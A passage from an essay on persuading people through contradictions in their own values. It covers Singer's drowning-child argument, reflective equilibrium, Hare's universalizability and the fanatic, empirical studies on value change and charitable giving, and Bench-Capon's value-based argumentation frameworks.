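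However, a lot depends on what it means to accept a reason. Suppose a doctor who has no religion tells a sick patient that his faith excuses the ill from fasting. The exemption gives the doctor no reason to eat, but she can sincerely accept that it gives the patient one. Bernard Williams would call this an internal reason, one the patient could reach by sound deliberation from motives he already has. If Dowding's condition allows the doctor to offer this reason, it also allows Ana's argument. Otherwise the condition seems to me too strict, because it rules out a conversation that respects the patient and does him good.

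Disclosure is the more useful test, and much of the research on reframing would have trouble passing it. Feinberg and Willer modelled their articles on newspaper opinion pieces, whose readers expect the writer to mean what she writes. If campaigners wrote such articles on a large scale, citizens would find it hard to tell whose agreement was real. *Motive Matters* argues that Rawls's account of democratic legitimacy is seriously vulnerable to this kind of insincerity. Reframed messages may also work partly by making readers think that the writer is one of them. If so, a writer who admits that she isn't should expect a smaller effect than these experiments found.

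## Showing that a person's own values conflict

Ana can also argue from positions Ben has already taken. He supported banning cars outside his daughter's school because it would clean the air, but he opposes the congestion charge even though he agrees it would clean the air too. Ana can try to show him that these positions conflict, and she doesn't have to teach him anything about traffic to do so.

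Suppose Ben defended the school ban with a general principle. He would then hold three views:

1. The city should restrict driving wherever this would give people cleaner air.
2. The congestion charge would restrict driving and give people cleaner air.
3. The city should not introduce the congestion charge.

Arguments from consistency generally combine a principle the person accepts, a judgment the person makes about a case, and a claim that the principle covers the case. Each of the three may seem reasonable on its own, but they can't all be right.

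Ana wants Ben to give up the third view, but the contradiction gives him no more reason to drop that one than either of the others. It shows only that the three views cannot all be true. Ben could support the charge, but he could also narrow his principle or decide that the charge would not clean the air. Philosophers say that one person's *modus ponens* is another's *modus tollens*, meaning that one person can validly reason from a principle to its surprising consequence, while another can validly reason from the falsity of the consequence to the falsity of the principle.

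### The drowning child

The best-known argument of this kind dates from November 1971, when a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees and richer countries had sent a fraction of the money needed to keep them alive. The philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
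2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving money, without sacrificing anything of comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give.

Singer didn't argue for the first premise, and told readers who rejected it that they "need read no further". To illustrate the second, he imagined walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. He said he ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant beside a child's death. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), he describes putting the case to his students, in a version where the rescue would also make them miss their first class. They all agreed that they would have to rescue the child.

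Most people who say this also think there is nothing wrong with buying clothes they don't need. They may admire someone who gives the money to famine relief instead, but they don't blame someone who keeps it. Singer thought these judgments were inconsistent. He also offered a weaker principle, that we must prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The stronger principle could require people to give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it prevented. The weaker one might require them to give up only new clothes, but it still makes giving a duty.

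One way to resist the conclusion is to deny that the two cases are alike. The child in the pond is nearby, and the refugees are thousands of miles away. Singer replied that distance may affect how well we can help, but that relief agencies had largely removed this difficulty. He added that anyone who accepts impartiality can't count a person for less just because he is far away. Another difference is that millions of other people could also help the refugees, but someone who sees a child drowning is not excused because others are standing around the pond doing nothing.

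Singer also answered a subtler argument from numbers, that he need give only £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. That conclusion doesn't follow when most people give nothing, because the premise only describes what would happen if everyone gave.

The utilitarianism.net *Study Guide* to Singer's article lists three more possible differences: salience, repeatability and emergencies. Repeatability seems the most serious to me. Someone saves the drowning child once, but after she gives to famine relief, another child will be in danger tomorrow. If she passed a drowning child every morning for the rest of her life, she might well wonder whether she had to wade in every time.

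She could also weaken the principle to say that people must make small sacrifices to save lives only until the total becomes large. That would explain why she must save the child in the pond and limit what she owes, but most people in rich countries would still have to give something. She could avoid this by holding that people must rescue only those they come across, but she would then need a reason to believe that rule besides the fact that it lets her keep her money.

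She could also change her judgment about the pond and say that walking past is permissible. This would be consistent, but almost nobody does it, which is why Singer chose the example. Or she could accept his conclusion and give, though she may not keep giving. A philosophy teacher commenting on a blog post about such arguments wrote that several of his students had given to charity after reading Singer, but those he followed up with had stopped after the semester ended.

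Singer insisted that his conclusion followed, however strange it seemed, unless someone rejected the principle or found a flaw in the argument. That is true, but a reader may find the conclusion strange enough to reject the principle. If a common judgment about the pond can count in the principle's favour, a common judgment about buying clothes can presumably count at least a little against it.

### Deciding what to give up

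People who agree about the contradiction may resolve it differently because they started out with different levels of confidence in the claims. Suppose Carla and Dev, the two residents who disagreed about the council's honesty, have never compared the pond with famine relief. The table shows how sure each of them is of three claims before and after they realise the claims can't all be true.

| Claim | Carla before | Carla after | Dev before | Dev after |
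|---|---|---|---|---|
| I must save the child in the pond | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| There is no important difference between the pond and famine relief | 90% | 79% | 60% | 18% |
| I may keep my money | 60% | 18% | 90% | 79% |

The calculation assumes that Carla and Dev treated the three claims as independent until they noticed the clash. For Carla, the chance that all three were true was 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 51%. She now knows that they can't all be true, so she rules out that case and rescales the remaining 49% to total 100%. Her confidence that she may keep her money becomes (0.60 − 0.513) / 0.487, or 18%. Dev does the same calculation with two of the numbers swapped. Carla therefore decides that she should give, and Dev decides that there must be a difference he hasn't yet identified.

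Philosophers usually describe a longer process of revision, which John Rawls named *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgments, the ones she makes calmly, with enough information and without a stake in the answer. She then looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and continues until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this a formal expression of what moral and political philosophers ordinarily do. Ozy used the same term for the point at which an ideally informed person would stop revising.

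Norman Daniels distinguished a narrow version of the method, which compares only judgments and principles, from a wide one that also includes rival moral theories and background views, such as views about what a person is or what morality is for. On the wide version, Dev has to ask whether the idea that distance matters fits the rest of what he thinks, including his view on whether a pilot who bombs a village from a great height is less to blame than a soldier who shoots the villagers.

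The usual objection is that people who start with different judgments may finish with different principles, each in equilibrium. Even people who start with the same judgments may disagree in the end. Two theories might each fit all but one of their judgments, with a different exception for each, and people would have to decide which exception was worse. Rawls declined to ask whether everyone would reach the same principles. Daniels hoped that arguments about background theories would bring people closer to agreement, but he didn't claim that they must.

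This is a serious problem if reflective equilibrium is meant to produce agreement, but less serious if it is only meant to help a person decide what to think, since she has to start from something she already believes.

It is hard to dislodge a systematic ethical position using considerations its holder would accept. Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji start from this observation in a proposal that Millgram (2014) discusses in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*. Someone who has worked on her views for years has already removed many of the contradictions an opponent might use, and could in principle do this for a repugnant outlook as well as a decent one. It is easier to find a contradiction in Ben's views, because he has probably never thought about the school ban and the congestion charge together.

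### Hare and the fanatic

R. M. Hare, who taught moral philosophy at Oxford, looked for a contradiction that people couldn't escape by adjusting their principles. He thought he had found one in the meaning of "ought".

Richard Hare held that moral judgments are *prescriptive*, so someone who sincerely says that a thing ought to happen wants it to happen. He also held that they are *universal*, so they apply to every case of the same general kind, whoever is in it. An essay on utilitarianism.net, *Richard Hare*, gives an example of a mistake in reasoning, in which someone thinks it wrong for you to break a promise to him, but not for him to break the same promise to you in exactly the same situation.

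The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes the main example in Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison.

1. B says, "I ought to put A in prison."
2. Since moral judgments are universal, B must accept a principle such as "Creditors ought to imprison their debtors if there is no other way to get paid."
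3. This principle implies that C ought to put B in prison.
4. Since moral judgments are prescriptive, B must want C to do so.
5. B doesn't want this, so he can't sincerely say that he ought to imprison A.

The argument doesn't depend on B actually being in debt. Even if he owes nothing, he must be willing to go to prison in the imagined case where he is in A's position.

Hare accepted that anyone could escape the argument by declining to make moral judgments, as B does if he says only that he *will* put A in prison. He also admitted that the argument would fail against a *fanatic*, someone so committed to an ideal that he would accept being its victim. A fanatical creditor thinks that all debtors, including himself, deserve to suffer. Philosophy Now's *RM Hare (1919-2002)* gives the example of a sincere Nazi who thinks that all Jews should be killed, and agrees that he should be killed too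 if he turns out to be Jewish. He is consistent, and imagining himself in the victim's place doesn't change his mind.

Hare later tried to close this escape in work that culminated in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that someone who imagines being in another person's position must take on that person's preferences as if they were his own. To judge what everyone ought to do, he must consider the preferences of everyone affected and weigh them only by their strength. His own ideal counts as just one more preference. If a creditor's wish to see debtors punished has a strength of 9, and three debtors each have a wish of strength 5 to stay out of prison, the debtors' total of 15 outweighs his 9. Hare thought it possible but unlikely that a creditor would rather go to prison himself than see debtors treated leniently. He thought fanatics more often failed to give enough weight to what they would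 want in the other person's position.

This version works better against a lone fanatic than against a group of them. If ten creditors hold the ideal with the same strength, their total is 90, and on this version the debtors should go to prison.

Many critics doubted that the meaning of "ought" could commit anyone to a theory as specific as Hare's form of utilitarianism. Zeno Vendler questioned the imagined exchange of places. He accepted that "I" simply picks out whoever is speaking, but this doesn't show that there is a bare self that could have been anyone. Hare maintained that "I might be Napoleon" was true, and even that he could consider being a stove, though he wouldn't care what happened to him if he were one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that imagining what it was like to be Napoleon would have been enough. That might make someone feel more torn about Waterloo,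 but it wouldn't oblige him to give Napoleon's wishes any particular weight.

It is also unclear which preferences should count. People have preferences about their neighbours' diets and sex lives, including things that will never affect them, and Hare did not settle whether to count these.

Hare's two arguments seem to me to fail in different ways. The first depends on what B happens to want, so it can't persuade someone who wants something terrible badly enough. The second can persuade him only if he counts everyone's preferences equally, and refusing to do that is what makes him a fanatic. Hare may have sensed the difficulty. He described a dream of standing on a mountain, pleased to have found a way of answering moral questions rationally, until the mist cleared and he saw the graves of other philosophers who thought they had done the same.

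### Confronting people with their own values

The psychologist Milton Rokeach tested what happens when people see a conflict in their own values, in experiments at Michigan State University in the late 1960s. His students ranked 18 values by importance. Some of them then saw the average ranking from earlier students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter suggested that the earlier students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. The students also saw that supporters of civil rights demonstrations tended to rank equality higher than opponents did, and they compared these results with their own rankings. A control group only ranked the values.

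The students who went through this *value self-confrontation*, which took less than an hour, ranked equality higher afterwards, and the difference was still there 15 to 17 months later. Months after the session, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People wrote to both groups, and these students joined or otherwise responded more than twice as often as the control group.

A student could have pointed out, though, that ranking freedom above equality is not a contradiction. Rokeach thought the students were troubled by a clash between their rankings and their picture of themselves as decent people. This might also explain why they raised equality, when caring less about freedom would also have made their rankings more consistent. In *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, Grube (1976) set out to test whether self-confrontation can move values only in a direction that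 protects a person's self-esteem. If so, the method will not persuade people who would think less of themselves for agreeing.

The students may also have wanted to impress the researchers. *Evaluation apprehension as a factor in the Rokeach Value Change Paradigm*, a thesis on this possibility, varied whether messages hinted that people would be judged and whether they should rank the value "a world of beauty" higher or lower. A wish to impress would better explain why students changed their rankings that day than why they answered a letter months later. But the students had also learned how their peers ranked the values, and some may have followed the group they admired.

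In 1979, Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube tried the method in a half-hour television programme, *The Great American Values Test*. The local stations of all three national networks showed it at the same time in the Tri-Cities area of Washington State, but viewers in nearby Yakima couldn't see it. People who watched without interruption later gave more weight to the values it promoted, including equality and a world of beauty, and gave more money in response to letters from related causes. But they chose to watch to the end, and people willing to spend half an hour examining their values may have been more willing to change them.

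The method has also helped people lose weight. *Value self confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* reports that successful dieters tended to value wisdom more than happiness, compared with unsuccessful ones. The researchers randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to self-confrontation, a group discussion or no treatment. The self-confrontation group lost more weight over two months and kept it off for another year, apparently because they had come to value wisdom more relative to happiness. Wanting to be both happy and thin isn't inconsistent, so they were probably responding to the successful dieters as an example worth following. A review of the literature, *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors* (1994), found support for lasting change but said that important questions remained, especially about how it happens.

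Two later experiments, reported in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015), used a real contradiction. They tested agreement with the principle that, when lives are at stake, people should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this principle but also think it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others.

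In the first experiment, 195 people judged a series of cases. The last case was the surgeon's for some people and unrelated to morality for the others. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember their answer later. People who had just considered the surgeon agreed with the principle 0.79 standard deviations less. Among the 67 people who came back about six hours later, the difference was still 0.59.

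Some people in the second experiment rated the principle only after the delay. They too agreed with it less if they had read about the surgeon, so they seem to have changed their minds without anyone asking them to compare the two. If you picked one person at random from each of these groups, the one who had not read about the surgeon would have the higher rating about 67% of the time.

Six hours is a short time, and about two thirds of the participants in each experiment didn't return. It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. Horne and colleagues note that some people may not have thought of killing an innocent person when they first read "whatever means necessary". If so, they learned from the surgeon's case what the principle meant, and may still have cared just as much about saving lives. They gave up a general statement they had probably never had to defend and kept their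 judgment about a vivid case. Horne and colleagues expect people with strong or publicly stated convictions to deny that the case falls under their principle, as Dev did with the pond.

### Ethics classes and meat

According to Hare's theory, someone who sincerely says that she ought to stop eating meat will intend to stop. Researchers can use university ethics classes to see whether students who accept an argument for giving up meat act on it.

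In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, between two topics. One group read an article by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals in factory farms. The other read an article by Singer on charity. Each group then spent 50 minutes discussing its article and could watch a related video. Singer and Cokelet expected the students who studied meat to buy less of it, but Schwitzgebel, who had found in earlier research that ethicists behave no better than other professors, expected no detectable effect.

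Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat ethics and stayed at 52% in the other group. In an anonymous survey, 43% of the group that studied meat ethics agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the other group.

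The researchers had also sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Of the students who used them, 10% chose a meal without meat or fish, whichever topic they had studied. But students used only a third of the vouchers, and the result is compatible with a difference of up to about six percentage points in either direction, so it doesn't contradict the receipts.

In the earlier study, all the instructors who taught meat ethics were vegetarians, which may have influenced students as much as the argument did. The same three researchers therefore used instructors with a variety of diets in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), and showed film of factory farms to only half of the classes. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't. Among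 113 students with receipts, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, and may have fallen further among those who saw the film. That share didn't change in a comparison group of 226 other students.

The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from finding out whether the change lasted. They describe a similar study by Jalil and colleagues. Economics students who learned about meat's effects on health and the climate bought less of it at first, but they had roughly returned to their old habits by the end of the year.

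A good class on meat may help students realise that they already object to causing suffering for trivial reasons, but it may also change their beliefs by teaching them how factory farms treat animals. We can't tell from the studies how much each contributed.

Singer's own article was less successful. In the 2020 study, students who read it were slightly less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have reacted against the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up, since Singer counted $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. Either way, many seem to have kept their judgment about luxuries and looked for a way to avoid the argument's conclusion.

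### Arguments that raise donations

Other researchers have tested arguments like Singer's with real money. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues told American adults that they might win $100 and asked how much they would give to an effective charity. People who first read a version of the pond argument offered $41.83 on average, compared with $35.66 for people who read nothing. People who instead saw a photograph and story of one poor child offered $45.51 on average, which was not significantly more than those who read the argument.

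The evidence that the argument increased giving is weaker than it sounds. The increase was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the 95% confidence interval included zero. Readers also didn't rate their own moral responsibility to poor children significantly higher than the control group did, so they may have given more without accepting Singer's conclusion.

Schwitzgebel had been less successful with arguments he helped to write. In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), he, Christopher McVey and Joshua May compared philosophical arguments with a story about a child helped by donations. By his account, the stories increased giving and the ordinary arguments never did. He and Fiery Cushman wondered whether their arguments were just bad, and offered $1,000 for a better one.

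Schwitzgebel's *Study results* reports that he and Cushman chose 20 of about 100 entries and tested them on roughly 2,500 people, each of whom had a chance of winning $10 and could give some of it away. They then tested the best five again on new participants. People who read one of the five gave between $3.32 and $3.98 on average, depending on the entry, while people who read part of a school science textbook gave $2.58. The differences among the five were too small to say which was best.

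Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry, about trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds people. They claimed that a $25 donation could prevent someone from going blind, and asked readers how much they would pay to save their own child's sight. Most would pay $25,000 if they could afford it. Singer and Lindauer then argued that the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much as the suffering of one's own child. Since $25 is a thousandth of $25,000, a reader who agrees has a reason to donate.

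This argument is cleverer than the pond argument in one respect, because readers can't reject it by saying that they are entitled to put their family first. Even if they care a thousand times more about their own child than about a stranger's, they still have to give.

It is harder to tell whether the contradiction itself persuades people. A further experiment, reported in *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, tested 90 arguments on 8,982 people. Arguments raised more money when they mentioned children, described what a donation would do, or stressed that a small amount could do a lot of good. Saying that all people are equivalent was one of the less useful features, although arguments from consistency often depend on it. Much of the effect may therefore come from correcting people's beliefs about how little it costs to help.

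Some data favour arguments that start from the concern people already have. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, contrasts the Golden Rule with the approach of the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi. People applying the Golden Rule imagine being someone else, much as Hare asked them to do. Mengzi instead asks people to notice how they feel about someone close to them and extend that feeling to others in a similar position.

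In *What types of argument convince people* (2024), Schwitzgebel tentatively analyzes the 90 arguments and reports that people gave no more after arguments that involved taking another perspective than after the others. They gave $3.85 on average after the six arguments that extended concern in Mengzi's way and $3.38 after the rest. But one of the six, which also mentioned children, poverty and cheap mosquito nets, was the most successful of all 90, at $4.88. If about a sixth of the readers of the six saw that one, the other five averaged about $3.64, which reduces the advantage from 47 cents to 26.

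### How people avoid the conflict

People rarely notice conflicts among their own values, even though these arguments suggest such conflicts are common. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed that this is because weighing one important value against another is difficult and unpleasant, so people do it only when they have to. In his studies, students who ranked two clashing values high and close together wrote about the issue in a more complex way and were more likely to acknowledge a trade-off. When one value mattered much more to them, they tended to play down the other. Ben, who gives driving a weight of 5 and clean air a weight of 1, can dismiss clean air without much thought.

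Some trade-offs also seem immoral even to consider. In an experiment published by Tetlock and colleagues in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to save a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant. In one version, the administrator could spend a million dollars on the transplant or on other things the hospital needed. Tetlock called this a *taboo trade-off*, because it sets something people regard as sacred, such as a child's life, against money. In another version, the administrator had to choose between the boy and another sick child. This was a *tragic trade-off*, because both options involved something sacred.

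People thought better of the administrator if he took a long time to choose between two children, but worse of him if he took a long time to choose between a child and money, even if he eventually saved the child. They seemed to think that a decent person wouldn't have needed to weigh a child's life against money.

Hospitals and governments make such choices constantly, because money spent on one patient can't be spent on another. Tetlock found that people will often accept these choices if officials describe them vaguely enough, for example by saying that they weighed the relevant considerations and did what was morally right. The vagueness lets people go on believing that life is priceless while supporting a budget that puts a price on it.

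A persuader who points this out may make people angry without making them think. If Ana asks Ben how many minutes of driving he would trade for a given risk to his daughter's lungs, he may decide there is something wrong with her for asking. She would probably do better to ask why he wanted clean air outside the school but not on the road his daughter takes to get there.

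## A formal model of argument between people who rank values differently

When Ana gives Ben a reason to support the congestion charge, he can object, she can reply, and he can object to her reply. Whether each move succeeds may depend on which values Ben puts first. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, built a formal model of disputes like this. In his model, two people can know the same arguments, agree on which ones are objections to which, and still disagree about which objections succeed. The model also shows that people can sometimes reach the same conclusion however they rank their values.

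### Perelman's audiences

Bench-Capon took his main idea from the philosopher of law Chaim Perelman. In *The New Rhetoric*, Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca held that a speaker always addresses an argument to an *audience*, and that the argument's force depends partly on what that audience values. Both sides in a lawsuit may argue soundly from different values, and the judge then has to decide which value matters more.

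Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the example of a dispute about tax. Some people want to raise taxes to promote equality, and others want to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side may accept that the other's policy would work, and both may think equality and enterprise are good. They disagree because they rank the two differently.

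To model this, Bench-Capon extended a framework published in 1995 by another computer scientist, Phan Minh Dung, which ignores the content of arguments and records only which ones attack which. A *value-based argumentation framework* has five parts:

- a set of arguments
- an attack relation, which lists the arguments that each argument attacks
- a set of values
- a map from each argument to the one value it promotes
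- a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values

An audience is simply a ranking, so two people who put the values in the same order belong to the same audience. An attack defeats its target unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. In symbols, *x* defeats *y* for audience *p* if

*x* attacks *y*, and *p* does not rank val(*y*) above val(*x*),

where val(*x*) is the value that *x* promotes. Two arguments that promote the same value can therefore always defeat each other's claims if they attack, whatever the ranking.

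When an attack fails, a person can accept both arguments. She might say that cutting taxes would help enterprise, but that the government should not do it because equality matters more.

An audience should accept a set of arguments that can stand together. No argument in the set may defeat another, and if an outside argument defeats a member, some member must defeat that outside argument in turn. The set should also be as large as these conditions allow. If the successful attacks don't form a loop, there is exactly one such set, and a simple procedure finds it:

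1. Delete every attack that fails for this audience.
2. Accept every argument that nothing now attacks.
3. Remove every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no arguments remain to sort.

Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does, and *indefensible* if none does. "Objectively" is a strong word for this, because a new argument can lead some audiences to reject a conclusion that every audience had accepted.

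### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that isn't his fault. Before collapsing into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation?

| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
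| A | Hal may take the insulin, because people may use others' property to save their lives | Life | – |
| B | It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights | Property | A |
| C | If Hal compensates Carla, he doesn't infringe her rights | Property | B |
| D | Nobody should die because they are poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he couldn't pay | Life | C |

Coleman's view rests on the first three arguments. The law professor George Christie added argument D, reasoning that if Hal wouldn't have to pay if he were poor, he shouldn't have to pay if he has money.

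Suppose an audience ranks life above property. B's attack on A fails because A promotes the higher value. Nothing attacks D, so the audience accepts it, and D defeats C. With C defeated, nothing defeats B, so the audience accepts both A and B. It concludes that Hal infringed Carla's rights but was justified, and that he need not pay.

If an audience ranks property above life, D's attack on C fails. The audience accepts C, which defeats B, so nothing is left to attack A. It concludes that Hal was justified in taking the insulin but has to compensate Carla. The audience also accepts D, since nothing attacks it, but D does not change this conclusion.

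Both audiences accept A, so they agree that Hal could take the insulin. Those who put life first think his need outweighs Carla's rights, while those who put property first think he doesn't violate her rights if he compensates her. The two audiences still disagree about whether he has to compensate her.

Without values, every attack would succeed. D would defeat C, so B would defeat A, and Christie's argument on behalf of the poor would show that Hal should have left the insulin alone. Ranking the values prevents this because the chain of objections starts with life, moves to property and then returns to life. If life ranks higher, B can't defeat A, and if property ranks higher, D can't defeat C. Bench-Capon shows that one can always stop following a line of objections once it returns to an earlier value.

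This also explains why some sensible replies persuade nobody. Suppose someone who wants Hal to compensate Carla answers Christie with argument E, that poverty is no defence for theft. E promotes property and attacks D. It changes no one's mind, because people who put life first reject it and people who put property first already thought that Hal should pay.

An argument from life has more effect. Let F be the objection that Hal endangers Carla's life by taking her insulin. F attacks A, and C attacks F because Carla can replace the insulin if Hal pays for it. A also attacks E. The people who put life first now reject A, because C promotes only property and can't defeat F. The people who put property first still accept A.

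So now the argument for saving Hal's life succeeds only with people who rank life below property. Bench-Capon calls this interesting, but it also suggests a problem with the example. If Carla can replace her insulin in time, she isn't in danger, and people can recognize that whether or not they value property. C defeats F by correcting a belief about what will happen, yet in the model it counts as an appeal to property.

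### Why facts come first

People who discuss the case often assume that Hal checked that Carla had plenty of insulin. This fact, G, attacks F, because Hal does not endanger Carla if she has enough left. But if fact were an ordinary value, someone could rank life above it and still insist that Carla was in danger.

Bench-Capon therefore treats fact as a value that every audience ranks highest. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon defend this with the philosopher John Searle's idea that beliefs have to fit the world, while in acting we try to make the world fit what we want. So different values can justify different choices, but letting values decide what is true would be wishful thinking.

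Once G defeats F, both audiences accept A again:

| Arguments in play | Accepted if life ranks above property | Accepted if property ranks above life |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| A to F | B, D, E, F | A, C, E |
| A to G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G |

The new fact settles whether Hal was justified without changing how anyone ranks the values. People can still disagree about whether he should pay, because that disagreement never depended on how much insulin Carla had.

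If nobody knows how much insulin Carla had, someone can answer G with H, the claim that she didn't have plenty. G and H attack each other, and people can't use a ranking of values to choose between them because both are claims of fact. People who put life first accept A if they believe G and reject it if they believe H. People who put property first accept A either way, because for them C defeats F. A persuader who knows that her listener puts property first doesn't need to find out how much insulin Carla had.

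In Bench-Capon's model, the listener can settle an uncertain fact in whichever way suits him. To be sure of persuading him, the speaker must either find an argument that succeeds on every ranking of values and every version of the facts, or settle the facts first. Kahan's experiment about climate scientists suggests that settling the facts may be difficult, since people's values were associated with whom they accepted as an expert.

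### Loops and long calculations

G and H attack each other in a loop, and so do the two arguments about tax. In Dung's framework, a person could defend either side of the tax dispute but would have no reason to choose between them. Ranking the values breaks the loop. If equality ranks above enterprise, the argument from equality for higher taxes can defeat the argument from enterprise for lower taxes, but not the reverse.

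Any loop containing more than one value breaks in a similar way, because somewhere in it an argument promoting the lowest-ranked value attacks an argument promoting a higher-ranked one, and that attack fails. As long as no loop contains only arguments for the same value, each complete ranking gives exactly one set of accepted arguments.

A loop of attacks can even produce agreement between audiences that rank values differently. Suppose that *x* attacks *y*, *y* attacks *z* and *z* attacks *x*, where *x* promotes life and the others promote property. If every attack succeeded, nobody could consistently accept any of them. But an audience that ranks life higher accepts *x*, because *z* can't defeat it. An audience that ranks property higher also accepts *x*, because *x* can't defeat *y*, and *y* then defeats *z*, the only argument that attacks *x*.

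In a loop of four arguments, whether the two audiences agree depends on the order of the values. If arguments for life and property alternate, each audience accepts the pair that the other rejects. If the two life arguments are next to each other, both audiences accept the same pair.

Ranking values doesn't help with a loop in which all the arguments promote the same value. Bench-Capon thinks such a loop is a sign of flawed reasoning, or of a dilemma that people should resolve before arguing about what to do. That seems too dismissive of real dilemmas. Tetlock's hospital administrator, who had to choose between two sick children, could reason well and still find an argument that promotes life on each side.

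For one complete ranking, a computer can find the accepted arguments in time roughly proportional to the number of arguments and attacks. Checking every ranking can take much longer, because two values have only two possible rankings but ten values have 3,628,800.

Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, proved that deciding whether at least one audience accepts an argument is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed ranking leads to acceptance, but no known method always finds such a ranking quickly. Deciding whether every audience accepts an argument is *co-NP-complete*, which means that a computer can quickly confirm that a particular ranking leads to rejection, but no known method can always rule out such a ranking quickly. These results matter less for ordinary disputes, which often involve only a few values. If Ana knows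 Ben's ranking, she needs to calculate the result only for him.

It is also easy to work backwards from all the arguments a person accepts to a ranking of values that explains them. Suppose someone accepts exactly A, B and D in the original case. B attacks A, so she can accept both only if she ranks life above property. Bench-Capon and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds such a ranking for any complete list of accepted arguments, if one exists. This is possible because the model already fixes which value each argument promotes. The bets of the woman whose husband was paralysed were harder to interpret because both her beliefs and her values were unknown.

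### Rankings that emerge from the argument

People rarely begin an argument by saying how they rank their values. Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* (2002) describes a game in which the ranking emerges during the argument. A defender states a claim and a challenger attacks it. Only the challenger can declare a ranking, because the defender is trying to persuade him.

Suppose the case doesn't include the fact about Carla's supply, and the defender claims that Hal may take the insulin. The challenger replies that this endangers Carla's life, and the defender answers that Hal can compensate Carla. The challenger then declares that he ranks life above property. On that ranking the appeal to compensation fails, and the defender has no other reply. She has failed to persuade him, but she can keep her own view because his ranking doesn't bind her.

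The defender may also have to use reasons that she herself would not find persuasive. Bench-Capon thinks this isn't necessarily insincere, because she believes the conclusion on other grounds. One could defend moral reframing in the same way, though Rawls would also require the speaker to say openly that she doesn't share the listener's premises.

When people defend several claims at once, each can sometimes persuade the other. Suppose the defender says that Hal may take the insulin, and the challenger says that he must pay for it. Given arguments A to F, the challenger can defend his claim against Christie's argument only by ranking property above life. But on that ranking, compensation answers both objections to taking the insulin, so he has to accept the defender's claim too. The defender can keep her claim only on the same ranking, so she has to accept that Hal must pay.

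Bench-Capon compares this to the common tactic of getting someone to commit to an answer on an easy question and then applying it to a harder one. Ana did much the same when she reminded Ben of the school ban. The tactic has the same weakness here, because the challenger can give up his claim about payment instead of accepting hers.

The 2007 paper adopts Searle's view that people usually form their preferences between values by reasoning about what to do. Its dialogues therefore start from the arguments a person wants to accept, the ones he wants to reject, and the optional ones he is willing to accept or reject. An opponent attacks the arguments the person wants to accept, and a proponent defends them by adding optional arguments or committing himself to preferences between values.

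The 2005 version of *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* recommends starting with the reply that commits the proponent to the least. He should first look for a compatible argument that defeats the objection without any new preference. If he can't find one, he should declare a preference, and only then try an argument that needs a preference to succeed. His last resort is an argument that conflicts with his existing position unless he adds further preferences. If a position defends everything he wants to accept, he can reach it through some dialogue of this kind.

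Bench-Capon and colleagues apply the method to a new version of Hal and Carla's case with four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth. Suppose both have money. Hal wants to take the insulin, and Carla wants him to compensate her.

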